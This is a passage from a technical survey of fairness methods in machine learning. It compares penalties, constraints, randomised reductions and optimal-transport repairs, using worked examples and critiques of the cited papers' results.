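### Why small batches exaggerate unfairness

Large models train on small batches because using the whole dataset at every step takes too much computation. MMD is especially demanding, since comparing each of about 34,000 people with everyone else takes more than a billion comparisons. On average, a random batch has the same mean log loss as the full dataset, but Rychener and colleagues proved that the batch estimate of a fairness penalty is generally too high.

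The squared gap between two groups' average scores is a simple example. Its expected value in a batch is

true squared gap + (variance of A's scores / number from A) + (variance of B's scores / number from B)

Suppose the groups have identical score distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a batch of 64, the expected squared gap is as large as these real gaps would produce:

| People from A | People from B | Apparent gap |
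|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 7.5 points |
| 61 | 3 | 18 points |
| 63 | 1 | 30 points |

The excess does harm because it differs between models. It grows with the variance of the scores, so a model can reduce it by giving everyone in a group similar scores, even when the differences between them help prediction. This pressure is strongest in the rare group, because the formula divides each group's variance by the group's size. If a group makes up 1% of the data, about half of all batches of 64 will contain nobody from it, so the penalty can't compare the groups in those batches.

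Rychener and colleagues correct this for squared MMD by leaving out each person's comparison with themselves. Such comparisons always have a similarity of 1 and make up three of the nine within-group comparisons when a batch has three members of a group. The correction needs at least two people from each group. Sampling batches to meet this requirement distorts the prediction loss, so they correct that too.

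Lowy and colleagues found a different solution for the chi-square penalty. Each of its terms has the form a²/b, where a and b are averages over people. Estimating the averages from a batch and then squaring and dividing them causes the bias. They avoid this with an identity:

a²/b = maximum over w of (2wa − w²b)

For a fixed w, the expression on the right only adds and subtracts multiples of averages. Each person therefore contributes a separate term, and even a batch of one gives an unbiased estimate. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting w, which has one value for each combination of decision and group. This resembles adversarial training, but the adversary is a small table of numbers that is easy to optimise. Lowy and colleagues proved that, with any batch size, the method converges to a point where the objective is nearly flat, which may not be the best solution.

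They tested it on the Adult dataset with batches of 1 to 64 people. With batches of one, the rival methods did no better than randomly replacing some of a classifier's predictions with "low earner". With batches of four, the new method nearly matched its results on the full data. It also did almost as well when they hid 90% of the entries for sex.

The clearest figures come from an experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each digit has a typical colour in the training images, but the test images are black and white. Treating colour as the sensitive attribute should stop a model from relying on it. Without a penalty, the test error was about 80%. With batches of 64, the new method beat three rivals, including Mary's, by more than 20%, and it still beat them when the rivals used batches of over 1,000. The experiment is good evidence about estimation, but it measures accuracy on new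 images, not fairness between people.

Another of their tests, which combined up to 18 yes-or-no attributes in the Communities and Crime data, is harder to interpret. Eighteen attributes give 262,144 possible groups, but the dataset has only 1,994 records, so nearly all the groups must be empty.

Even with the bias removed, the penalty is still insensitive to rare groups, because the chi-square divergence weights each group by its size. Suppose a classifier refuses everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants and approves half of everyone else. The penalty is 0.0099, about the same as for a ten-percentage-point gap in approval rates between two groups of equal size.

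### Does a smaller divergence give better control?

In December 2025 Liu and colleagues sorted fairness penalties into three families. One matches statistics of the predictions across groups, such as average scores. Another aligns the internal representations that a neural network computes for each group, often using MMD. The third reduces the dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute, as HSIC, the prejudice remover and adversarial methods do. Liu and colleagues then proposed a penalty based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between the groups' predictions. It uses the same three averages as MMD:

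CS = ln(similarity within A) + ln(similarity within B) − 2 × ln(similarity between A and B)

For groups A and B above, again with a width of 0.2, this is about 2.3. MMD measures the distance between two points that represent the groups, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between them.

Liu and colleagues justify the new penalty partly with a proof that, for two bell curves, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They call this a tighter bound and argue that it helps explain the penalty's effectiveness. But a smaller value doesn't by itself mean better control of dependence, because halving any penalty also makes it smaller, and doubling its weight cancels the change. When the two curves have the same spread, the proof's Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so either penalty would lead to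 the same model at a suitable weight.

The proof also uses half of the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence that Liu and colleagues define and train with. The full divergence equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence when the two curves have the same spread, and the inequality can fail when their spreads differ. If the means are 4 apart and the variances are 0.5 and 1, the full Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 10.7, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 8.1 in one direction.

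Lowy and colleagues make the opposite argument. The chi-square divergence is at least as large as the mutual information, so a model with a small chi-square divergence must have small mutual information too. That guarantee is sound, whereas a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence guarantees much less about the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two curves with the same mean, one ten times as wide as the other, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 1.6 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is as much as 47. Still, a measure's larger size doesn't show that penalizing it will produce a better trade-off with accuracy, because the penalty weight can offset that too.

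The way a penalty changes with the size and kind of the gap can matter. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence grows slowly when two groups' scores have very different spreads, which might make training more stable, though that has to be tested by experiment. Liu and colleagues compared their penalty with the mutual-information penalty described earlier, which the table lists as the prejudice remover. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

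| Data and attribute | Accuracy, prejudice remover | Accuracy, Cauchy-Schwarz | Parity gap, prejudice remover | Parity gap, Cauchy-Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 81.8% | 83.3% | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Adult, race | 82.1% | 83.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 65.0% | 64.3% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.2% | 65.6% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| ACS-I, sex | 80.0% | 81.9% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| ACS-I, race | 80.3% | 80.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

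In every row, the method with the smaller parity gap is also less accurate. Different penalty weights could produce that pattern even if the two methods were equally good. The trade-off curves are better evidence for the new penalty because they vary the weights. At most levels of accuracy, the new penalty had the smallest parity gap of the five tested. On Adult, its gap didn't rise sharply until accuracy reached about 85%, three points higher than for the prejudice remover. Its gap in true positive rates was also smaller than the prejudice remover's in all six settings. For sex on Adult, where the prejudice remover had widened that gap, the new penalty narrowed it to 2.3 points.

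### Back to mutual information

MIFair, Monnier and colleagues' extension of the prejudice remover to combined sensitive attributes, also handles more than two possible predictions. Users change the fairness requirement by changing the variable whose mutual information with those attributes is penalized. Demographic parity uses the prediction, equal opportunity uses the prediction only among people with positive labels, and equal accuracy uses whether the prediction is correct.

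Monnier and colleagues estimate the mutual information by counting, so the batch problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. With eight groups and yes-or-no decisions, the estimate from a batch of 64 would average roughly 0.05 even if the classifier were perfectly fair, which is more than the 0.032 from approving 30% of men and 10% of women. In their main experiment on Adult, they therefore used all 33,916 training records as a single batch, which reduces the error to about 0.0001 but is impractical for large models.

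The eight groups in that experiment combined sex, race and relationship status, and the smallest made up about 2% of the data. A strong enough penalty brought the approval rates of all eight groups within 20 percentage points of each other. Monnier and colleagues describe this limit as commonly accepted, but it would still allow rates of 30% for one group and 10% for another. Equal opportunity was harder to achieve, particularly for non-white groups, because only about a quarter of the records have positive labels. When the task was to predict hair colour in the CelebA photographs, with four groups defined by sex and whether a person was labelled "chubby", the strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

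Monnier and colleagues also compared MIFair with Cho's kernel density method on Adult, using 20 groups defined by race and sex. They measured unfairness by adding up the differences between each group's approval rate and the overall rate. Without a penalty, the total was 1.10 and accuracy was 84.6%. At the highest weight reported, MIFair reduced the total to 0.19 with 78.8% accuracy. The kernel density method reached 0.02 with 76.0% accuracy at its lowest reported weight, and higher weights only made it less accurate. Monnier and colleagues emphasise MIFair's better accuracy, but at these settings it also left about nine times as much unfairness. They matched the methods by the fraction of each one's maximum penalty weight, which isn't a like-for-like comparison.

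## Should unfairness be penalised or forbidden?

Developers often know how much unfairness they can accept, but they can't specify it directly with a penalty. An employer following the 80% rule can't tell in advance which penalty weight will bring women's hiring rate up to 80% of men's. The employer has to train a model, measure the ratio, change the weight and train again. With a constraint, the developer sets the limit and the solver looks for the most accurate model within it, as in the first of Zafar's two formulations.

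Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. One of their experiments required a classifier to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Among the weights that met the requirement, the one closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, whereas a method that adjusts the weight during training reached the target with 84% accuracy. A finer search might have found a suitable weight, as they concede, but each trial requires a full training run.

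### When can a weight reach the limit?

The method that adjusts the weight uses a Lagrangian, which combines the loss and the limit:

loss + λ × (gap − ε)

Here ε is the largest gap allowed, and λ is a multiplier that can't go below zero. After each improvement to the model, the method updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (gap − ε))

If the limit is 10 percentage points, the gap is 30 points and the step size is 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. Once the gap is below the limit, λ falls. If the step size is zero, λ never changes and the method is an ordinary penalty.

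In convex problems such as Zafar's, a suitable fixed weight λ generally gives the constrained solution, so the only difficulty is finding it. Other problems may have no such λ. Suppose a developer can choose among three models and wants the lowest error with a gap of at most 10 points. The last three columns give the error plus the weight times the gap.

| Model | Error | Gap | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.3 |
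|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20 points | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| B | 18% | 10 points | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| C | 19% | 0 points | 19 | 19 | 19 |

B is the right choice, but no weight gives it the lowest weighted sum. It beats A only at weights above 0.3 and C only at weights below 0.1. On a graph of error against gap, B lies above the straight line from A to C, so minimising a weighted sum never selects it.

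The Lagrangian method has trouble here too, because at any moment it also minimises a weighted sum. It picks A while λ is below 0.2, which makes λ rise, then switches to C, which makes λ fall. Ramirez and colleagues report the same failure on a small mathematical example, where the method found the right answer only after they damped the changes in the multiplier.

Penalising only the part of the gap above 10 points can solve the problem, because B then has the lowest total loss at any weight above 0.3. Ramirez and colleagues criticise adding the whole gap to the loss at a fixed weight, but they exempt penalties like this one.

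### Putting limits on decisions

Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, let users set limits on the rate of positive decisions in any group. A user could impose the 80% rule, for example, by limiting men's rate to 1.25 times women's. To make the rates continuous, they count each person as max(0, min(1, ½ + z)) of a positive decision, where z is the linear score. Someone with a score of 0.2 counts as 0.7, and anyone above 0.5 counts as 1. Training then proceeds in rounds:

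1. Start with a model that meets the limits. If all the coefficients are zero, everyone counts as half a positive decision, so the groups' rates are equal.
2. Replace each person's contribution with a convex function that is never below it and equals it at the current score.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem, using multipliers to enforce the limits.
4. Repeat from the new model.

A model that meets the limits under the replacement functions also meets them under the original ones, so no round can break a limit or make the objective worse. Unlike Zhang's later bounds, the replacement functions change as the model does. The final result still depends on the starting point.

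On the Adult dataset, Goh and colleagues' method was more accurate than Zafar's covariance constraint at every level of fairness, and it reached ratios that the constraint could not reach at any setting. The ratio they requested was also a good predictor of the ratio they got.

A limit that holds for the training data may fail for new people. In 2018 Michele Donini and colleagues studied this problem for constraints on the difference between two groups' average losses. If each wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1, the bank in the first loan example has an average loss of 0.25 on creditworthy applicants of either sex, so it meets even a limit of zero. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) generalises this approach and gives bounds on both error and unfairness. As the training sample grows, the chosen model's error approaches the lowest possible within the limit, and any unfairness above the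 limit shrinks to zero. But to make training practical, Donini's group replaced counts of wrong decisions with the linear measure that Lohaus and colleagues later criticised, and a model can satisfy a limit on that measure and still make unfair decisions.

### A game with a randomised result

In the three-model example, the developer can do better than B by choosing between A and C at random. If the developer tosses a coin for each applicant and uses A for heads and C for tails, the expected error is 17% and the expected gap is 10 points, assuming both models favour the same group. Changing the odds gives the other points on the straight line between A and C.

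Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, built a method on this idea that works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. They treat training as a game between two players, a learner that chooses classifiers and an auditor that sets multipliers:

1. The auditor starts with multipliers that cancel out, so the first classifier is an ordinary one.
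2. The learner trains the best classifier for the current multipliers.
3. The auditor raises the multipliers on the limits that the classifier breaks, keeping their total below a cap, B.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither could gain more than a small amount, ν, by changing its average choice.
5. The finished system picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision.

In step 2, the multipliers change the loss for approving people from each group. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the auditor has added 0.2 to the loss for approving a man and subtracted 0.2 from the loss for approving a woman.

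| | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who would repay | 1 | −0.2 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Woman who would not | 0 | 0.8 | Refuse | 0.8 |
| Man who would repay | 1 | 0.2 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Man who would not | 0 | 1.2 | Refuse | 1.2 |

Each applicant's label is the decision with the lower loss, and the weight is the difference between the two losses. This is close to the Eindhoven group's reweighing, except that the weights change with the classifier's decisions. If the adjustment exceeded 1, the labels of women who would not repay would flip to "approve", as in massaging.

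Agarwal and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier nearly meets the fairness limits and is nearly as accurate as the best randomised classifier that fully meets them. But the guarantee is loose. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, demographic parity for two groups could take about 26 million rounds, and a group's approval rate could still exceed the limit by 10 percentage points, not counting sampling error. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which the logistic regressions and boosted trees in their experiments don't necessarily do. Even so, the method generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and separate thresholds on four datasets.

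The randomness is harder to defend, because two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, and a person who is refused might succeed by applying again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which trains one classifier for each multiplier in a range and lets the user choose among them. It performed almost as well on new data, but it brings back the search over weights, and it can't find models like B.

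Most learning algorithms also need a smooth objective, and counts of decisions aren't smooth. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) noticed that only the learner needs a smooth objective, because the auditor just has to measure the gap to set the multipliers. They give the learner a smooth surrogate and the auditor the real counts, so the auditor keeps raising the multiplier while the decisions break the limit. The surrogate must never be smaller than the real quantity, which rules out a simple gap in average scores. Lohaus's SearchFair later divided the work in a similar way.

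Cotter and colleagues also proved that the randomised result needs at most one more model than there are limits. With a single limit, as in the three-model example, two models are enough. This matters for neural networks, because storing and running thousands of them would be impractical.

### Calculating the penalty from the limit

A penalty can also deliver a chosen level of fairness if the developer can calculate the right weight. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, do this for linear regression. They first use the sensitive attributes to predict each of the other features and keep only the residuals, which are uncorrelated with those attributes. The model then predicts the outcome from the sensitive attributes and the residuals. The user sets a limit, r, on the share of the predictions' variance that comes from the sensitive attributes:

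share = variance from sensitive attributes / (variance from sensitive attributes + variance from residuals)

A ridge (L2) penalty shrinks only the coefficients of the sensitive attributes. Suppose the two variances are 2 and 8, so the share is 20%, and the user sets r at 5%. The first variance has to fall to 0.42. If there is only one sensitive attribute, its coefficient must shrink to 46% of its original size. A formula gives the penalty weight that achieves this, so the user doesn't need to find it by trial and error.

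Scutari and colleagues report that, at the same level of fairness, their method predicts better than Zafar's models and an earlier method by Komiyama and colleagues that has the same limit. At r = 0, the residuals are uncorrelated with the sensitive attributes, which is weaker than the complete independence they describe, so predictions could still follow a pattern like that of the lender who refused every 40-year-old. For any r above zero, the model also uses the sensitive attributes to predict.

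### Constraints for neural networks

Neural networks have all these difficulties because their objectives aren't convex and developers estimate both the loss and the gap from small batches. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) found no algorithm with guarantees for this setting. One algorithm it tested, from *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu, 2025), adds a penalty on squared violations to the Lagrangian. Used alone, such a penalty needs an ever-larger weight, which makes training unstable, but the Lagrangian's multiplier lets the weight stay fixed. Huang and colleagues proved that the algorithm works with one example per step, but only for smooth objectives and linear constraints.

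Kliachkin and colleagues tried it on income data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, limiting the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. They compared it with a ready-made penalty on differences in accuracy. The second column shows how far the two groups' rates of positive predictions were from their average, in percentage points.

| Method | Distance from average rate | Error on new data |
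|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 9.8 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 9.1 | 21.1% |
| Huang's algorithm | 8.3 | 22.3% |
| Same algorithm without smoothing | 5.8 | 24.4% |
| Switching between loss and constraint | 10.3 | 21.2% |

The constrained methods that narrowed the gap more than the penalty also made more errors, so the table doesn't show that constraints are more efficient. The last method kept closest to its limit on losses during training, yet its predictions were slightly less equal than those of a model trained with no fairness term, so limiting losses evidently does not control decisions. In a second test, with five groups defined by marital status, a carefully tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms, but Kliachkin and colleagues found that its results were sensitive to the penalty's weight.

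Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, build the constraint into the network. A final "fairness layer" replaces each batch of scores with the closest set of scores that meets the limit. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of men and women, with average scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the limit on the gap between the averages is 0.1. The layer lowers every man's score by 0.15 and raises every woman's by 0.15. Because the layer is present during training, the rest of the network can adapt to it.

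They compared the layer with penalties by predicting the wages of 1,200 employees. The average error had to be almost exactly zero in each of ten groups, such as managers and people over 50.

| Method | Limits met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |
| Same adjustment, made only after training | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
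| Penalty, weight 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |

In this test the layer used the employees' true wages to make its adjustments, so it could not have made them for somebody whose wage was unknown. The image tests avoid that problem. In detecting smiles in CelebA, the best network was 91.8% accurate with the layer and 88.8% when the adjustment came after training. With either an ordinary or a strict penalty, accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing. But the limit allowed a gap of only 0.001 in the average score, and Troxell and colleagues chose penalty weights mainly to meet it. The test shows that penalties are a poor way to force a gap almost to zero, but it is little guide to how they perform under looser limits.

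The layer's guarantee also covers only average scores, not decisions. The layer needs everyone's group when it makes predictions, and a person's score can depend on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues use a multiplier that allows violations in single batches and limits only the average violation over the long run.

### What penalties still do better

A fixed penalty needs only one extra term in the loss, and it works with the usual software and training schedules. It is also slightly faster, since adjusting a multiplier added about 5% to training time in one of Ramirez's tests and under 2% in another. Its stability matters more, because noisy estimates from small batches make multipliers fluctuate, and the damping that steadies them has its own settings to tune.

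Penalties also suit cases where no particular limit is justified. A company might want to reduce a gap as far as it can without losing much accuracy, but have no reason to accept 9 points and reject 11. If no model can meet a limit, a fixed penalty still produces a compromise, while the multiplier enforcing the limit keeps growing until someone stops the training.

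## How did optimal transport enter fairness penalties?

Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the least total cost. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich generalised it in 1942 by letting the mass at one point go to several destinations. In fairness research, the mass is a group's features or scores, and the aim is to give every group the same distribution while changing them as little as possible.

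### Sorting and pairing scores

When each person has a single number, such as a score, the optimal transport plan is to sort both groups by that number and pair people of equal rank.

| Rank | Group A | Group B | Distance | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The average distance, about 0.167, is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups. Their means, 0.5 and 0.4, differ by only 0.1 because group B scores higher in the middle pair, which offsets part of group A's higher scores in the others. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the average squared distance, here 0.19, so it gives large differences more weight. If the groups differ in size, percentiles replace ranks.

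In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) proved that the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the example, the rates differ by a third when the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.6 and 0.9. Those ranges cover half of all thresholds, so the average gap is half of a third, or 0.167.

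A distance of zero therefore means equal acceptance rates at every threshold, which Jiang and colleagues call strong demographic parity. This partly solves the threshold problem described earlier. The two groups in that example had equal average scores, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between their score distributions is 0.36.

When the distance is small but not zero, acceptance rates can still differ widely. If 40% of one group score 0.52, 40% of the other score 0.48 and the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups, the distance is only 0.016. At a threshold of 0.5, the acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points.

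### Repairing the data

Making groups match requires choosing a common distribution. The usual choice is the barycentre, the distribution that minimises the total transport cost from all the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the population. When the values are single numbers and the cost is squared distance, the barycentre's value at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' values at that rank. If groups A and B are the same size, these averages are the midpoints in the table.

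In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed repairing training data by moving each feature separately in this way. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues extended the repair to several numerical features at once, for two groups. People described by several features have no natural order, so a solver has to search for the pairing that requires the least total movement. When the groups differ in size, one woman's weight may be split among several men. Averaging her destinations would leave the two groups slightly different, so del Barrio and colleagues keep all of them as weighted copies of her record.

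They tested this on 29,825 records from Adult, using five features such as age and working hours. They trained ordinary classifiers and then repaired only the test records. With logistic regression, women's rate of positive predictions rose from half of men's rate to match it, while the error rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%. The error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rose much more, from 16.8% to 20.5%.

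Del Barrio and colleagues also give an upper bound on the accuracy lost through repair, proportional to the distance that the data move. The bound fails as stated. Suppose men and women already have identical features but income depends entirely on sex. The repair moves nothing, so the bound is zero. Yet a classifier given both the features and sex is always right, while one given only the features does no better than one that ignores them. The proof does not account for this loss because it lets the classifier keep using each person's group after the repair.

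Del Barrio and colleagues partially repair data by moving a random selection of people all the way to the barycentre. Moving everyone part of the way can leave the groups perfectly distinguishable. If one group's values lie between 2 and 3 and the other's between −3 and −2, for example, the groups don't overlap until everyone has moved 80% of the way. To pass their test for the 80% rule with logistic regression, Del Barrio and colleagues had to repair 30% of people, which gave an error of 20.7%. Moving everyone required 55% of the distance and gave an error of 21.4%. Like Agarwal's randomised classifier, random repair can give identical people different decisions.

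Barycentres are still difficult to compute for data with many features. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares solvers on this kind of repair and reports that those working directly on the data points tend to improve fairness but lose accuracy, while neural solvers tend to keep accuracy but leave some unfairness.

### From repair to penalty

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, applied transport to a classifier's scores instead of its inputs. Their penalised logistic regression minimises

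α × log loss + (1 − α) × β × sum over groups of the Wasserstein-1 distance from the group's scores to the barycentre

where α and β set the penalty weight. At each step, the solver matches people's scores to points in the barycentre, and the penalty pulls each score towards its match. A "blind" version uses the sensitive attributes in training but not in prediction.

They also propose a post-processing method called quantile matching. It sorts each group's scores into 100 bins and replaces them with the scores in the corresponding bins of the barycentre. In theory, this changes the fewest decisions, averaged over all thresholds. With two groups of unequal size, the Wasserstein-1 barycentre is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's scores have to change.

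The table gives the error at a threshold of 0.5, followed by the Wasserstein-1 distance added up over all pairs of groups.

| Data | No constraint | Penalty | Blind penalty | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 4 groups by race and sex | 14.2%, 0.81 | 19.9%, 0.04 | 23.0%, 0.02 | 17.4%, 0.04 |
| German credit, 2 age groups | 24.8%, 0.10 | 30.6%, 0.003 | 30.6%, 0.01 | 25.8%, 0.02 |
| Bank deposits, 5 age groups | 9.4%, 0.61 | 11.4%, 0.05 | 11.4%, 0.02 | 10.0%, 0.06 |
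| Communities and Crime, 8 groups by race | 11.6%, 7.65 | 31.3%, 0.04 | 31.3%, 0.05 | 32.1%, 0.68 |

The penalties nearly eliminated the distance, but on three datasets the penalised models probably did this by giving nearly everyone the same decision. About 30% of the German applicants are bad risks, about 11% of the bank's clients subscribed, and 30% of the communities count as high-crime by definition, so a model that always predicts the more common outcome is wrong at those rates. Both penalised models made about as many errors as that, and their acceptance rates at a threshold of 0.5 hardly differed between groups. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest distance, which favours such models.

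Quantile matching was more accurate on every dataset except Communities and Crime. Jiang and colleagues put more emphasis on the error averaged over 100 thresholds, though this average matters little to a lender that uses one threshold. The non-blind penalty did better on that average than quantile matching on all but the bank data.

Their experiments do support the case against equalising decisions at only one threshold. On the bank data, an older method that shifts each group's scores to equalise acceptance at a threshold of 0.5 cut the disparity at that threshold from 0.135 to 0.018, but raised the total distance from 0.61 to 1.06.

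### Neural networks and other kinds of fairness

Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019) built a similar penalty for neural networks in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*. It is based on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two groups' score distributions. They estimate both distributions from the whole training set or a large sample of it, and use the small batch only to compute adjustments to the network. This should reduce how much small batches exaggerate the measured unfairness.

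On the Adult dataset, the penalty raised women's rate of positive predictions from 37% to 68% of men's, which is still below the 80% rule's threshold. Accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, compared with about 75% for labelling everyone a low earner. Unlike Kamishima's original penalty, this one led to more positive predictions, and women's false positive rate rose from 5% to 20%.

A test on handwritten digits shows when such a penalty can help accuracy. Risser and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits of 5 or more. They turned about half of the images upside down and mislabelled 65% of the upside-down sevens in the training data. On correctly labelled test images, the network recognised 91% of the upside-down digits of 5 or more with the penalty, up from 83% without it, while overall accuracy barely changed. Demographic parity was the right requirement because the true share of digits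 of 5 or more was the same among upright and upside-down images.

The penalty was less reliable on CelebA, where the network predicted whether annotators had called a celebrity attractive and the sensitive attribute was being labelled "young". One group's positive rate could reach 60% of the other's with little loss of accuracy, but raising it above 80% greatly reduced accuracy. At high penalty weights, some runs ended up inaccurate and clearly unfair, with one group's positive rate at about 30% of the other's.

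Risser and colleagues also offer a version that matches the groups' squared errors, which they connect with equalised odds. But equalised odds can hold even when the groups' error rates differ. For example, it holds if both groups have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 50%. If 30% of one group's labels are positive and 10% of the other's are, their overall error rates are then 22% and 14%.

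Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, extended the DeepMind method to regression and nonlinear models. They also offer a simple way to trade fairness for accuracy after training, by moving each score a fraction t of the way to its place in the barycentre. At t = 0.5, the top scores in the first example move from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.825 and 0.675, which halves the difference between them. If the original predictions were the best possible, moving the scores halfway adds a quarter as much squared error as moving them all the way, because the added error grows with the square of the distance moved.

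They compared this with a Wasserstein-2 penalty on three regression datasets. The penalty never had both a lower error and a smaller remaining distance than moving the finished scores all the way. On a survey of young Americans, for example, the penalty had a mean squared error of 1.41, compared with 1.37 for moving the scores, and both left the same distance. A penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy had an error of 1.42 and left a slightly larger distance.

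Chiappa and colleagues also used transport for a causal kind of fairness. Suppose women apply more often than men to college departments that reject most applicants. The college might consider it fair for department choice to affect admission, but unfair for sex to affect it directly. The method estimates what the model would predict for a woman if she were a man along the unfair path only. When an unfair path runs through another feature, such as education, the model has to separate the part of education that sex explains from the rest. Transport helps make the rest independent of sex. On Adult, this roughly halved one measure of the remaining dependence, while the error rose from 19.5% to 20.6%. The user has to supply the causal diagram and decide which paths are unfair.

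### The fair predictor that changes least

In 2020 two groups independently proved that barycentres give the best fair predictor for regression with squared error. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, start from the most accurate predictor, which may use the sensitive attribute. The argument has three steps:

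1. A predictor that satisfies strong demographic parity gives every group the same distribution of predictions.
2. Moving a group's original predictions onto that distribution adds at least the squared Wasserstein-2 distance to the group's error.
3. The barycentre minimises the weighted sum of these distances, and matching ranks achieves that minimum.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the result with salaries. Suppose a quarter of candidates belong to a minority, and one of them has a predicted market salary of $40,000, higher than 60% of the minority's predictions. The majority candidate at the same rank has a predicted salary of $52,000. The fair salary for both is 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 52,000 = $49,000. They point out that the employer may pay more for such a pair, in this case $6,000 more. But there are three majority candidates for every minority candidate, so the total wage bill stays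 the same.

Le Gouic and colleagues call this procedure projection to fairness, because it finds the fair predictor closest to a given one. Their formula gives the exact amount of squared error that fairness adds. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, this amount is p(1 − p) times the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of their original predictions. For classifiers, the formula measures how far the scores move, not how many more decisions will be wrong.

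The method needs no retraining, and the adjustment can use people whose true outcomes are unknown. Chzhen and colleagues prove that it works on top of any model, but the guarantee is loose. With 1,000 people in the smaller group, the expected largest gap at any threshold could be as high as 19 percentage points. The measured gaps were much smaller. When they predicted students' grades from the survey of young Americans, an ordinary random forest had a mean squared error of 0.055 and a largest gap of 55 points between races. Their adjustment raised the error to 0.070 and cut the gap to 3 points. A constrained method by Agarwal and colleagues had an error of 0.065 and a gap of 7 points.

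These proofs weaken the case for a penalty when the aim is strong demographic parity, the original model is accurate and the law allows predictions to use the sensitive attribute. Under those conditions, adjusting the finished scores is already optimal. A penalty like Jiang's blind version can still help when the attribute is unavailable at prediction time.

### What comparing scores leaves out

Like the prejudice remover, most of these methods need a few distinct groups with enough members in each. Jiang and colleagues had to divide age into five bands for the bank data. Risser's penalty handles only one attribute with two values.

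Demographic parity is also the most common definition of fairness in this research. *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) notes that the main barycentre methods all use it and all predict a single number. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the approach to causal definitions of fairness.

A distance between scores also ignores everything else about the people who have them. In the first example, the person with 0.4 is paired with the person with 0.5 only because both rank second in their groups, though their qualifications may be entirely different. Two members of the same group with the same score also get the same adjustment, even if one scored low for lack of experience and the other because of a postcode. Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie addressed this problem in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022).

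## What did Buyl and De Bie change?

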